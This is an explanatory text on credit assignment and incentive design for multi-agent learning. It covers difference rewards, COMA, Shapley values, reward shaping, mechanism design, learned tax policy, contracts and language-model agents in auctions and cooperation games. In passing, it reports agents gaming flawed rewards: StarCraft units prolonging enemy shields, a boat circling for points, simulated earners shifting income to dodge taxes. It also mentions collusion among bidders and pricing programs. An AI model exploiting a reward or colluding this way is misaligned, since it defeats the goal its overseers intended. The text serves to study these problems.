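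For the two cars, let G be the total payoff. When both take the Autobahn (A), G is 6. If one car is removed, the other has the road to itself and G is still 6, so each car's reward is 6 − 6 = 0. The 3 points of congestion each car causes the other cancel its own payoff of 3. If one car moves to the beachfront road (B), G rises to 8 and that car's reward is 8 − 6 = 2.

| Difference rewards | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
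|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 0, 0 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 2, 6 | −2, −2 |

The crowded Autobahn is no longer an equilibrium, and the cars split up. The rewards still don't determine which car gets the Autobahn, because the total is 8 either way. Two identical cars that have to choose at random are therefore no better off than under the shared average.

The proof connects the reward to the measured score, which may not be what anybody wants. Suppose the first passenger actually values the Autobahn at 2 and the beachfront at 6, the reverse of the figures in the score. The measured total is still 8 for either split. The true total is 12 if car 1 takes the beachfront and 4 if it takes the Autobahn, but the difference rewards do not favour the better split. When a score is misleading, precise credit makes the agents better at raising it through unwanted behaviour. The StarCraft units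 that let enemy shields recover so they could damage them again would each have received accurate credit for the extra damage. Working out the true objective from a flawed score is a separate problem.

### A bar with seven nights

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested the idea on a bar-attendance problem. Every week, each of 168 agents must pick one of seven nights to attend. A night with y visitors is worth y · e^(−y/6), which is highest at 6 visitors, and G is the sum over the week. Six visitors every night would take only 42 agents, but the other 126 must attend too.

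The researchers compared three rewards. The first divided each night's value equally among that night's visitors, the second gave every agent G, and the third was the difference reward. The table shows a typical week after 2,000 weeks of learning.

| Reward | Attendance | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the night's value | Spread evenly | 3.25 |
| Team reward | In between | 6.01 |
| Difference reward | 6 on each of six nights, 132 on the seventh | 13.05 |

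The best plan crowds 132 agents into one night and leaves 6 on each of the others. Under equal shares, each agent on a night with y visitors receives e^(−y/6), so agents leave the crowded night for quieter ones until about 24 attend each night and the whole week is overcrowded. With the difference reward, an agent in the crowd of 132 receives almost exactly 0. Moving to a night with 6 visitors would lower that night's value from 2.207 to 2.180 and give the agent −0.027, so it stays.

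The team reward reached the optimum, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. In an easier version, where only one night counted, it took 1,250 weeks, or 5 times as long. The gap widened as the researchers added agents. The difference reward also requires less information, because an agent only needs to know how many came on its own night. Wolpert and Tumer put the difference reward's learnability at about 11 times that of the team reward, although their formula gives about 23 times for 168 agents spread evenly.

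The bar is an easy case because the agents influence one another only through their rewards. "The team without the agent" is harder to define when one agent's action changes what the others do next.

### Removing too little

In a second version of the bar, each leader had two followers that had to attend on the same night. Suppose there are two nights, and a trio scores 1 by going on night 1 and 0 by going on night 0. A correct baseline moves the whole trio to night 0, so the leader earns 1 − 0 = 1 for choosing night 1. A careless baseline moves only the leader and leaves its followers on night 1. The trio can never split like this in the bar, but the scoring formula still gives the split a score. If that score is 2, the leader earns 1 − 2 = −1 for choosing night 1, the better night, and 0 for choosing night 0.

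The proof fails here because the followers' attendance depends on the leader, so the subtracted term changes with the leader's action. The baseline has to remove everything the action affects, which Wolpert and Tumer call the agent's *effect set*. With scores chosen to make this mistake do the most harm, groups whose baselines left out the followers approached the worst possible result. Other groups started with randomly guessed effect sets and did almost as badly. At week 500, a program corrected those groups' baselines based on which agents' attendance was correlated, and those groups quickly reached the optimum.

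Real networks have many such side effects. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) studies routers that pass on packets of data. The usual method sends each packet along the path with the least delay for that packet. This can go wrong because of Braess' paradox, in which adding a road makes every journey slower. Suppose six drivers have two routes between two towns. Each route has a narrow stretch, where the delay is 10 for every car on it, and a wide stretch, where the delay is 50 plus 1 for every car. With three drivers on each route, everybody's delay is 30 + 53 = 83. A short cut is then built between the two narrow stretches, with a delay of 10 plus 1 for every car. The drivers settle with two on each old route and two on the short cut, so each narrow stretch carries four cars and everybody's delay rises to 92.

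In one small simulated network, adding a link raised the average cost per packet from 8.07 to 10.40 under cheapest-path routing. Under difference rewards, the same link lowered the cost to 7.88, so the cost under cheapest-path routing was 32 per cent higher. With lighter traffic on the same network, it was 41 per cent higher (8.35 against 5.93). Agents learning from difference rewards almost always avoided the paradox of added links raising costs, but not under the heaviest traffic on the network with the most choices. There, extra links raised their cost from 187.4 to 191.6, compared with a rise from 186.7 to 205.1 under cheapest-path routing.

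Wolpert and Tumer's experiments support the reward more than the particular learners. They present the learners as handicapped by crude effect sets and a primitive learning rule, but in these results a calculation that knew the load on every router made about half of the learners' decisions. Without it, the learners did worse than cheapest-path routing on the network with the most choices.

### When nobody can rerun the game

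To compute a difference reward, someone has to know what the score would have been without the agent. In the bar this takes one line of arithmetic. Elsewhere it takes an extra simulation for every agent, and some environments, including StarCraft, cannot be reset to an earlier state and replayed exactly. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the rerun with an estimate. Their method, COMA, trains a *critic*, a neural network that sees the whole state s and everybody's actions a, and predicts the team's future reward Q(s, a). Each agent then learns from

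Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(b) · Q(s, (b, a₋ᵢ)), summed over agent i's possible actions b,

where πᵢ(b) is the probability that agent i's current policy gives to b. The subtracted sum is a *counterfactual baseline*. It is the score to expect if the others do what they did and agent i chooses afresh. Suppose car 2 is on the Autobahn and car 1 takes each road half the time. An accurate critic predicts a total of 6 if car 1 takes the Autobahn and 8 if it takes the beachfront, so the baseline is 7. The Autobahn gets −1 and the beachfront gets +1.

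The designer no longer has to choose a default action, which can be difficult when, for example, the agent is a soldier in the middle of a battle. The baseline doesn't depend on the action the agent took, so it reduces noise without changing the direction of learning on average.

A naive critic would need one output for every combination of actions, or 100,000 for five units with ten actions each. Foerster and colleagues feed the teammates' actions in as inputs, so the network needs only ten outputs, one for each of the agent's own actions. A single pass per agent then gives all the values needed to compute its baseline. The critic is used only in training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations.

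The researchers tested COMA on StarCraft battles in which each unit saw only as far as it could shoot. The table gives the percentage of battles won, averaged over 35 training runs. The scripted rule tells units to run into range and attack one enemy at a time.

| Team | Separate critics (better of two versions) | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA | Scripted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
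| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

The two middle columns differ only in the baseline, so comparing them is the fairest test of counterfactual credit, which added 4 to 10 points. Most of the remaining advantage came from giving the critic full information during training. On the mixed team, the scripted rule still beat the average COMA run.

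### Shares that add up

Difference rewards need not add up to the team's score. With both cars on the Autobahn they add up to 0, although the total is 6. The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, divides the whole score. Imagine the agents joining the team one at a time, and give each the amount by which its arrival changes the score. An agent's Shapley value is its average over every possible order of arrival:

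φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], summed over every group S without i.

Here v(S) is the score of group S on its own, and |S| is the number of agents in it. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists the properties that make the formula attractive. The credits add up to the team's score, agents that contribute equally get equal credit, and an agent that never changes the score gets nothing.

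These properties don't make Shapley credit a good training reward, as the two cars show. If both take the Autobahn, whichever arrives first adds 6 and the other adds 0, so each gets 3. If both take the beachfront, the first adds 2 and the second takes that 2 away, so each gets 0. If they split up, they get 6 and 2 in either order. These are the same payoffs the cars started with, so under Shapley credit both cars go back to the crowded Autobahn. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) proves that Shapley credit is stable in "convex" games, where an agent adds at least as much to a large group as to a small one, but cars that get in each other's way add less to a larger group.

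The Shapley value is more useful than the difference reward for judging past work. Suppose two agents independently find the same software bug, worth 10 points to the team. Each agent's difference reward is 0, because the team would have scored 10 without that agent. Each agent's Shapley value is 5, which is a better guide for dividing a prize.

It is also expensive, as the number of groups doubles with every added agent.

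| Credit | Evaluations for n agents | For 10 agents | Factored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Difference reward | n + 1 | 11 | Yes, if the baseline removes everything the agent affects |
| COMA | n passes through the critic | 10 | As far as the critic is accurate |
| Exact Shapley value | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | Not in general |

With 20 agents, the last row exceeds a million, so practical methods approximate the Shapley value. *Shapley Q-value* (2019) trains a central critic to approximate it. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) links the instability of earlier methods to the large number of group values they must learn. It trains credits to satisfy the Shapley value's defining properties instead of working through the formula.

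### Hints that keep the equilibria

All of these methods start from a score that the agents do sometimes raise. If success is very rare, there is hardly any credit to divide, and designers add hints for intermediate progress. The boat that circled a lagoon for points shows how badly that can go. *Potential-based shaping* is the safe form. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the amount

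F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the learner's discount on later rewards. Over a run of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the hints add up to γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). If the final state has potential 0, only −Φ(first state) remains, and that was settled before anybody acted. The hints therefore change the total for every policy by the same amount.

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the single-agent proofs to several learners. Whatever the other agents do, an agent's best reply is the same with the hints as without them, so the Nash equilibria don't change. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) also proves the converse, that any hint that is not potential-based would change the equilibria of some game.

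This guarantee protects the optimal result when there is one agent, but only the *set* of equilibria when there are several. The hints can change which equilibrium the agents reach, because they affect what each agent tries early on. If the two cars receive difference rewards and an added potential draws car 1 towards the beachfront turning, car 1 will tend to try the beachfront first, car 2 will find the Autobahn empty, and they may well settle into that split. It is worth 12 if the first passenger secretly prefers the sea. A hint in the other direction could lead to the split worth 4, and the guarantee would still hold.

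Potential-based shaping also can't fix bad rewards. If the cars keep their selfish payoffs, the crowded Autobahn is the only equilibrium, and it remains so whatever potential function is used. Difference rewards help because they change the equilibria.

Experience matches the theory. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, by Devlin and Kudenko, says that shaping can significantly improve the final joint policy. *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that it can also make performance worse, depending on the task and the hint. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, by Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), combined shaping with difference rewards. Agents learned up to 23.8 times faster, or reached joint policies up to 196 per cent better, than with difference rewards alone. Those are the best cases, and they relied on a designer who already knew something about good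 play.

Using a potential also makes sense when credit estimates may be wrong. *MARS-RA* (2026) scores each agent's contribution by comparing agents, and adds the scores to the reward as a potential that changes during training. A mistaken score can then lead the learners to a worse equilibrium, but it can't create a new one.

### Credit inside a conversation

Teams of language models have a less tidy version of the same problem. In Malenfant's game, an agent with a 40 per cent share of the reward lost 0.05 by checking for its partner, although the pair gained 0.55. In training, the designer can give each agent the pair's whole net gain, so that checking earns it 0.55. Handing out the same gain twice doesn't matter here, as it would with money, because rewards in training are only numbers.

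For longer jobs, a team reward again gives too little information about which agents helped. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists eight levels at which training can assign credit, from the whole team down to a single token (a word or piece of a word). They include messages, roles, and the decisions of an *orchestrator*, the agent that starts other agents and gives them work. The survey finds that researchers have done the least work on orchestrators and messages. An orchestrator's worst decision may be to start an agent the job didn't need, even if that agent does everything right.

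Conversations are easier to replay than StarCraft games because a program can often go back to any point in the transcript, replace one message and let the team continue from there. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) uses such replays to calculate counterfactual credit. This requires generating a lot of new text. With four agents and three alternative messages for each, every practice problem needs twelve more continuations, some nearly as long as the original run. Replays are also less exact if an agent has since sent an email or changed a file that the program can't restore.

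*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses counterfactual credit to stop agents from free-riding on their partners. It describes the direct calculation as too computationally demanding for long texts, so it builds less demanding baselines that reflect each agent's role, mostly from text the team has to generate anyway. It also casts doubt on older methods that assume the team always does better when one member's part improves, since the effect of a message depends heavily on its context.

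*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes its method as based on the Shapley value. To reduce computation, however, the method scores a run, masks one worker's part, scores the run again and takes the difference. For the workers, this is a difference reward, so it is the type of reward that has the guarantee. But the masking leaves the other agents' parts in place. If a teammate's later message was a reply to the masked one, the baseline still contains the worker's influence, and the credit can be wrong, as it was for the leaders in the bar example.

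Such estimates are hard to check because nobody knows the true credit in a real conversation. *COSAC* (2026) therefore starts with a small artificial game in which the exact credit is known, before training teams on science questions and programming. It also includes a game based on "exclusive or", in which a team of two succeeds if exactly one of them acts. Averaged over what the partner might do, acting doesn't change the team's chance of success, so a model that adds up one number per agent assigns no credit for acting. A similar difficulty arises when two cars need to take different roads.

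### Letting a language model write the reward

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) proposes that people describe the behaviour they want in plain words and have a language model turn the description into reward code. Its example is an instruction that robots should work together efficiently without collisions, which it calls "more expressive than any scalar function".

That may be true of the sentence, but the robots learn only from the code, which is a scalar function and can be wrong in the same ways as any other. Somebody still has to decide how much delay to accept to avoid a near miss, and which robot waits when two meet in an aisle. If the designer doesn't specify these choices, the model will fill them in, and the designer may not notice.

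Models can correct some of their mistakes by trial. In Eureka, a model writes a reward, trains agents on it and uses statistics from the training to revise the code. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) objects that such methods treat a task as a single unit, so the code becomes complex and often needs human feedback or a long search. Its method has the model write simpler rewards for short subtasks. That should make each piece of code easier to get right, but as the flooded generator room showed, agents can complete every part of a job and still fail at the job as a whole.

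Training statistics are also hard to interpret when there are several agents. If both cars are on the Autobahn, a low total could mean that they learned badly or that they learned their rewards perfectly. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) observes that earlier methods left the language model to guess which incentive had caused a failure. It gives the model explicit measurements of which actions a reward favours and how the reward distributes credit, then compares it with a model that has the same tools but not the measurements.

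In a small game, a program can test whether a proposed reward is factored before any training. The two-car example needs only four comparisons, one for each car and each road the other might take, and the cars' own payoffs fail two of them. The test needs a numerical team score, which a phrase like "work together efficiently" doesn't provide.

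## Can rules make gaming unprofitable for agents with aims of their own?

Designers can choose rewards only for the agents they train. If two companies send robots to the same warehouse, each company has already chosen its robot's aim, and the warehouse owner can only set rules about who goes where and who pays whom. The owner also doesn't know how much each company minds waiting, and a company will exaggerate this if it expects to gain by doing so.

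Economists call the search for such rules *mechanism design*. The designer first states the desired outcome, then looks for rules that produce it. A *social choice function* specifies that outcome for every possible combination of the agents' preferences, for example "the loading dock goes to whichever company values it most". A *mechanism* is a set of rules that determines what the agents may do or report, and what outcome and payments follow. A mechanism that asks agents for their preferences is *incentive-compatible* if each agent does best by telling the truth when the others do. It is *strategy-proof* if telling the truth is best whatever the others report.

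By the revelation principle, the designer only has to consider truthful mechanisms, in which agents report their preferences and have no reason to lie. Suppose a more complicated mechanism reaches the right outcome because the agents bluff in a predictable way. The designer can replace it with one that takes their reported preferences, works out how they would have bluffed, and applies the original rules to those bluffs, so they gain nothing by lying. If no truthful mechanism can produce an outcome in equilibrium, then no other mechanism can either.

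### Paying for the trouble you cause

Three companies want the same loading dock at noon. It is worth 9 points to the first, 6 to the second and 4 to the third. If the highest bidder pays its own bid, the first company will try to guess the other bids and offer perhaps 6.5. If it guesses too low, the dock may go to a company that values it less. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The first company bids its full value of 9, pays 6 and gains 3.

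A lower bid of 7 would not reduce the price. It would change the result only if the best rival bid were between 7 and 9, and the company would then lose a dock it could have had at a profit. If the company bid 12, the result would change only when the best rival bid was between 9 and 12, and it would pay more than the dock is worth to it. The auction is strategy-proof because a bidder can't gain by misstating what the dock is worth to it.

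The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism* extends this idea to other decisions. Agents report what each outcome is worth to them, the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total, and each agent pays for the loss it causes the others:

payment = (the others' best total without the agent) − (the others' total in the chosen outcome).

After paying, an agent is left with everyone's total value minus the best total the others could have had without it. It cannot influence the amount subtracted, so it gains only by raising everyone's total. A difference reward is similar, but its baseline keeps the other agents' actions fixed, while this mechanism's baseline uses the best arrangement for the others without the agent.

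Suppose a road operator uses the mechanism to send car 1 along the Autobahn and car 2 along the beachfront. Without car 1, car 2 would have had the Autobahn to itself and earned 6 instead of 2, so car 1 pays a toll of 4. Car 2 doesn't reduce car 1's earnings, so it pays no toll, and each car is left with 2.

Now suppose the first passenger secretly values the Autobahn at 2 and the beachfront at 6. Difference rewards based on the wrong figures could not produce the better split, but here she has a reason to reveal the right ones. If she does, she gets the beachfront, the total is 12 and nobody pays, whereas if she hides them she risks being charged 4 for a road she doesn't want.

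The mechanism maximises a sum of values measured in money, so the designer has already chosen a welfare function that favours whoever can pay more.

### Three rankings that defeat a vote

When payments are impossible or unacceptable, the designer has only the agents' rankings. Suppose three agents must choose among outcomes X, Y and Z.

| Agent | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
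| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Any rule that picks an outcome whenever two of the three agents rank it first will sometimes let an agent gain by lying about its preferences. Here each outcome is ranked first by one agent, so the rule may pick any of them. If it picks X, agent 2 can gain by ranking Z first, because Z then has two first places and wins, and agent 2 prefers Z to X. If it picks Y, agent 3 can gain in the same way by ranking X first, and if it picks Z, agent 1 can gain by ranking Y first.

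Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that dropping the majority requirement doesn't help much. If at least three outcomes can win, agents can rank them in any order, and the rule doesn't use chance, then every strategy-proof rule lets one agent dictate the result. One way to prove this is to consider groups that get their way whenever their members agree. Under a strategy-proof rule, any such group with two or more members contains a smaller group that also gets its way, so repeating this step leads to a single agent who always does.

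Two firms that choose among three agreements by ranking them face this problem if the designer can't rule out any ranking in advance. The auction avoids it because the designer knows that each bidder would rather pay less and doesn't mind which rival gets the dock. Drawing one agent's name at random and granting its first choice is also strategy-proof, but it can pick an outcome that every other agent hates.

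### Two workers and one missing point

Payments raise a different problem when a team has to divide its earnings. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) studied teams in which nobody can observe how hard each member works, only what they produce together.

Suppose two workers each produce 8 points per hour, and working h hours takes effort worth h²/2 points. After h hours, the next hour takes about h points of effort, so working is worthwhile until h reaches 8. But a worker who receives half the output gains only 4 points per hour and stops at 4 hours.

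| | Hours each | Total output | Each worker's half | Cost of effort | Left for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the team | 8 | 128 | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| Equilibrium with equal shares | 4 | 64 | 32 | 8 | 24 |

Both would be better off if each worked 8 hours. But if one does, the other can cut back to 4 hours and keep 96/2 − 8 = 40 instead of 32. Unequal shares don't help, because a worker with share s works 8s hours, so the two together always work 8 hours instead of 16.

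Holmstrom's theorem covers every way of dividing the output, including bonuses and fines that the workers pay each other. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) explains why none of them works. At full effort, the last point of output takes its producer about 1 point of effort. If the output is 1 point short, nobody can tell who slacked off, so each worker must lose about 1 point, or slacking would leave them better off. With two workers, that requires a total loss of 2 points, but only 1 point is missing, and a team that shares out exactly what it produces can't take away the other point. With ten workers, it would have to take away 10 points for each missing point.

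The remedy is to stop dividing the whole output among the workers. For example, each of the two workers could receive 40 if the output reaches 128, and nothing otherwise. A worker who makes full effort then ends up with 40 − 32 = 8, while one who slacks ends up with zero or less. Someone outside the team has to keep the remaining 48, and Holmstrom saw having such an outsider as an advantage of firms with separate owners over partnerships.

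The owner can game this rule too. If output stops at 127, the owner keeps all of it, so the owner could pay one worker 50 to leave a few minutes early and keep 77 instead of 48. The rule also has a second equilibrium in which nobody works, because a worker whose partner stays home would need 16 hours to reach the target.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that the remedy can fail when workers dislike risk, but that this dislike makes another remedy possible. Under a "massacre" contract, if the result is poor, one member chosen at random collects fines from all the others. Fear of this gamble discourages shirking, even though the team still shares out exactly what it produces.

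Holmstrom's limit applies to agents that split a real payment, not to training rewards, which don't have to add up to anything.

### Friends and false names

A strategy-proof mechanism protects against one agent lying alone, but agents may still gain by colluding. In the auction for the dock, the companies with values of 9 and 6 could agree that the one with the lower value stays out. The price then falls from 6 to 4, and they can split the 2 points they save. Pricing programs have kept prices high without exchanging messages, so a ban on communication may not be enough.

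A single company can also pretend to be several. Suppose companies A and B each need two docks, and the pair is worth 10 to A and 8 to B. If both bid truthfully under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, A wins and pays 8. But if B registers as two companies that each bid 10 for one dock, their bids total 20, so both false companies win.

Neither bidder pays anything, because the best total for the others would be 10 without that bidder, and their total in the chosen outcome is also 10. B gets both docks for free, although A values them more. Setting up a false company takes a person some paperwork, but a program may be able to create thousands of accounts. The owner can check who is behind each bid, but that check has to come from outside the mechanism.

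### Knowing that honesty is safe

Strategy-proofness makes honesty the best strategy, but an agent may not realise this. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran second-price auctions among three bidders, each with a random value of up to 49 dollars. They chose four older models, including GPT-4o, because these still made mistakes. All four underbid, by 0.5 to 5.3 dollars on average. Their most common plan was to bid just below their value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids.

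When the researchers then raised the price step by step and asked the models at each step whether to stay in, the average shortfall dropped to between 0.1 and 1.2 dollars. With sealed bids, explaining that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays reduced the average error from 3.20 to 1.95 dollars. However, a stricter test across the four models did not confirm this improvement. Asking the models to think about their opponents increased the error by 0.76 dollars. More capable models already bid close to their true values, so these aids matter mainly for weak agents.

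Judging a mechanism only by its outcomes can hide such mistakes. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, two Llama models each played 30 rounds under a strategy-proof mechanism. The larger model bid its exact value every time and the smaller one did so only once, yet every round ended with the efficient outcome.

### A tax schedule that learns

Theorems give exact answers for simple settings. For more complicated ones, a designer can simulate the agents and train a program to write the rules. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) does this for income tax. In its simulation, four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. At the start of each of ten tax years, the program, called the planner, sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the agents share the revenue equally. Each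 agent learns to maximise its own utility, which rises with coins and falls with work, while the planner learns to maximise a welfare score.

In a simple economy with a single round of decisions, the planner arrived at almost the same taxes as a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In the larger simulation, it did better than the formula on both welfare scores that the researchers tried. With four agents on one map, it scored 8 per cent higher on an average of the agents' utilities, weighted towards those with low incomes, and 12 per cent higher on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent.

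The second score measures something narrower than its name suggests. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is 1 minus a rescaled Gini index, a common measure of inequality. Multiplying the two for N agents gives

2/(N − 1) × (the sum, over every pair of agents, of the poorer one's coins).

The score counts only the poorer agent's coins in each pair, so extra coins for the richest agent add nothing. Work isn't in the formula either, so the planner would accept any amount of extra work to get a poor agent one more coin. The choice of score also affected how the other taxes compared. The Saez formula always beat a schedule based on US federal tax when they were scored by the weighted average, but it often lost when they were scored by equality times productivity.

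High-earning agents did learn to game the taxes by moving income from one year to another so that more of it fell into brackets with low rates. Suppose the tax is zero up to 40 coins, 60 per cent from 40 to 160, and 10 per cent above that. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 72 + 72 = 144. If it earns 300 in one year and 20 in the next, it pays 86 + 0 = 86 on the same total income.

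Zheng and colleagues did not see this avoidance under the US schedule, where rates only rise with income, so uneven earnings bring no tax saving. The learned taxes still achieved the highest welfare scores, so the avoidance was not a failure by the planner's criterion, but it would be for a government that wants equal earners to pay equal tax. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the welfare ranking holds only if people have no responses beyond those in the simulation. The simulated agents could not, for example, hide their income or move abroad.

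### Contracts between learners

Agents can also change one another's incentives without a planner. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent can propose a *contract*, a rule for transferring reward between agents depending on what they do. The contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it. Agents can still choose any action, but the transfers are automatic, so no agent can break the contract.

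The two selfish cars could agree that whoever takes the Autobahn pays the other car 2 points. If both take it, the payments cancel.

| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |

With the contract, splitting up is an equilibrium and crowding the Autobahn is not. Both cars earn more than the 3 they would get without it, so they have a reason to sign.

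Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the agents can observe everything and may write any contract, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total reward. The proposer only has to leave the others what they would get without a contract and keeps the rest, so it gains most when the total is as large as possible. Car 1 would therefore do better to propose that it takes the Autobahn itself and pays car 2 just enough to accept the beachfront, with a heavy fine if car 2 takes the Autobahn. Car 2 gets 3, the same as before, and car 1 gets 5. The criterion measures only the total, not how it is divided. The theorem does not hold if more than one agent may propose contracts.

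The researchers tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. In one game, Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean, but they get no reward for cleaning it. The contract rewards them for each piece of waste they remove. Selfish agents did badly without contracts, and so did agents that could only give each other gifts. Contracts with ordinary training worked in the simpler games but not in the harder versions of Cleanup. The researchers therefore trained the agents on random contracts first, then let the proposer choose a contract. With this method, the agents in the more complex games almost always did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all the agents.

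The researchers wrote the form of each contract by hand, and the agents chose only the size of the payment. This prevented some obvious tricks. A payment for each piece of waste removed resembles the bounty on cobras, but agents in Cleanup cannot dump new waste to get paid for removing it.

### Language models write their own rules

Christoffersen and colleagues' agents had to be trained for each game, whereas language models can read a description of a rule and act on it. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. In the versions with contracts or a mediator, the models proposed the terms themselves and voted on them. A *mediator* plays for agents that delegate their decision to it, following a plan that everyone can see, such as "cooperate if all players have delegated,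 otherwise defect". On the scale below, 0 is the result if everybody defects and 100 is the result if everybody cooperates.

| Added rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Changing partners, with their records and their partners' records | 23 |
| Changing partners, with their own records only | 32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59 |
| Mediator | 70 |
| Contracts | 80 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium under a mediator or contracts. It can also be one under repetition or the fuller records, if play is likely enough to continue. Everybody defecting remains an equilibrium, so nobody could have predicted such different scores from the theorem. When they simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common, scores under both mediators and contracts reached almost 100.

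The average also doesn't show which models gained. With contracts, one version of Gemini 3 Flash scored 114, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

Contracts did worse in a simulated market where agents could break them. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, had 18 agents trade perishable goods for 200 rounds, while hostile agents gradually joined and cheated on every trade. Honest agents earned 1,556 points with a mediator, 1,209 with no added rule and 1,130 with contracts. Signing a contract took several steps, and an agent that broke one lost 6 points. Agents broke 21 per cent of the contracts that came due, and they made less than a quarter as many trades as without contracts. Ng and Shen ran each version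 only once, with one model, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

They also tried to defeat the mediator with cleverer opponents. The most harmful attack reduced the honest agents' earnings by 13 per cent. The attackers mentioned real trades, which anyone could look up, and added claims nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for somebody else. The attackers also flooded the market with tempting offers they never meant to honour. The mediator guaranteed the trades agents brought to it, but it could not stop agents from losing trust in honest partners.

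A contract can also do harm by leaving something out. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of models cross a board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the right colour for each step. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal in 61 per cent of games without a contract. This rose to 79 per cent when a program turned their agreement into code and enforced it, but fell to 46 per cent when the agreement stayed in ordinary language and a judge model interpreted it at every move.

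Coded contracts and contracts in ordinary language covered about the same number of squares, roughly 1.3 per player, so most pairs still had to trade for the rest. Players with coded contracts proposed 3.0 further deals per game, while players with ordinary-language contracts proposed only 1.4. In 94 per cent of the trades they turned down, players with ordinary-language contracts said they didn't need the trade because of the contract, even though the contract did not cover the whole route.

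## What helps when the criterion itself is wrong?

The players on the coloured board who turned down useful trades treated their contract as a complete account of what they needed. Agents usually treat a success criterion the same way, but they could treat it as evidence about the goal instead. Whoever wrote the criterion had particular situations in mind, and would probably have written something else if the goal had been very different.

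### Reading a reward in its context

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) turned this idea into a method. In its example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects only dirt and grass, so her reward favours short routes and penalises grass. She never considered lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally will drive into it if it lies on the shortest route.

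*Inverse reward design* assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment she has in mind. Write w̃ for the reward she wrote, w for a possible true reward and M for the training environment. The robot works out how it would behave in M if it followed w̃, and calls the value of that behaviour under w V. Then

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(βV),

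where a larger β means a more skilful designer. Multiplying this by the robot's initial belief in w, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives its new belief in w.

Suppose the training map has one route over dirt and one over grass, and Alice can write either "prefer dirt" or "prefer grass". She writes "prefer dirt". If the dirt route is worth 1 to her and the grass route 0, then with β = 2 the probability of her writing this is e²/(e² + 1), or 88 per cent. If the values are the other way round, it is 12 per cent. A robot that initially considered the two preferences equally likely should now be 88 per cent sure that she prefers dirt. But it has learned nothing about lava, because neither route crosses any. She would have written the same reward whether a square of lava was worth −10, 0 or +10 to her.

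Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose those three values are equally likely, and a shortcut across one square of lava saves 1 point. On average the shortcut is worth 1 point more than the detour, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample possible rewards and choose the route with the best worst case. At worst the shortcut is worth 9 points less than the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

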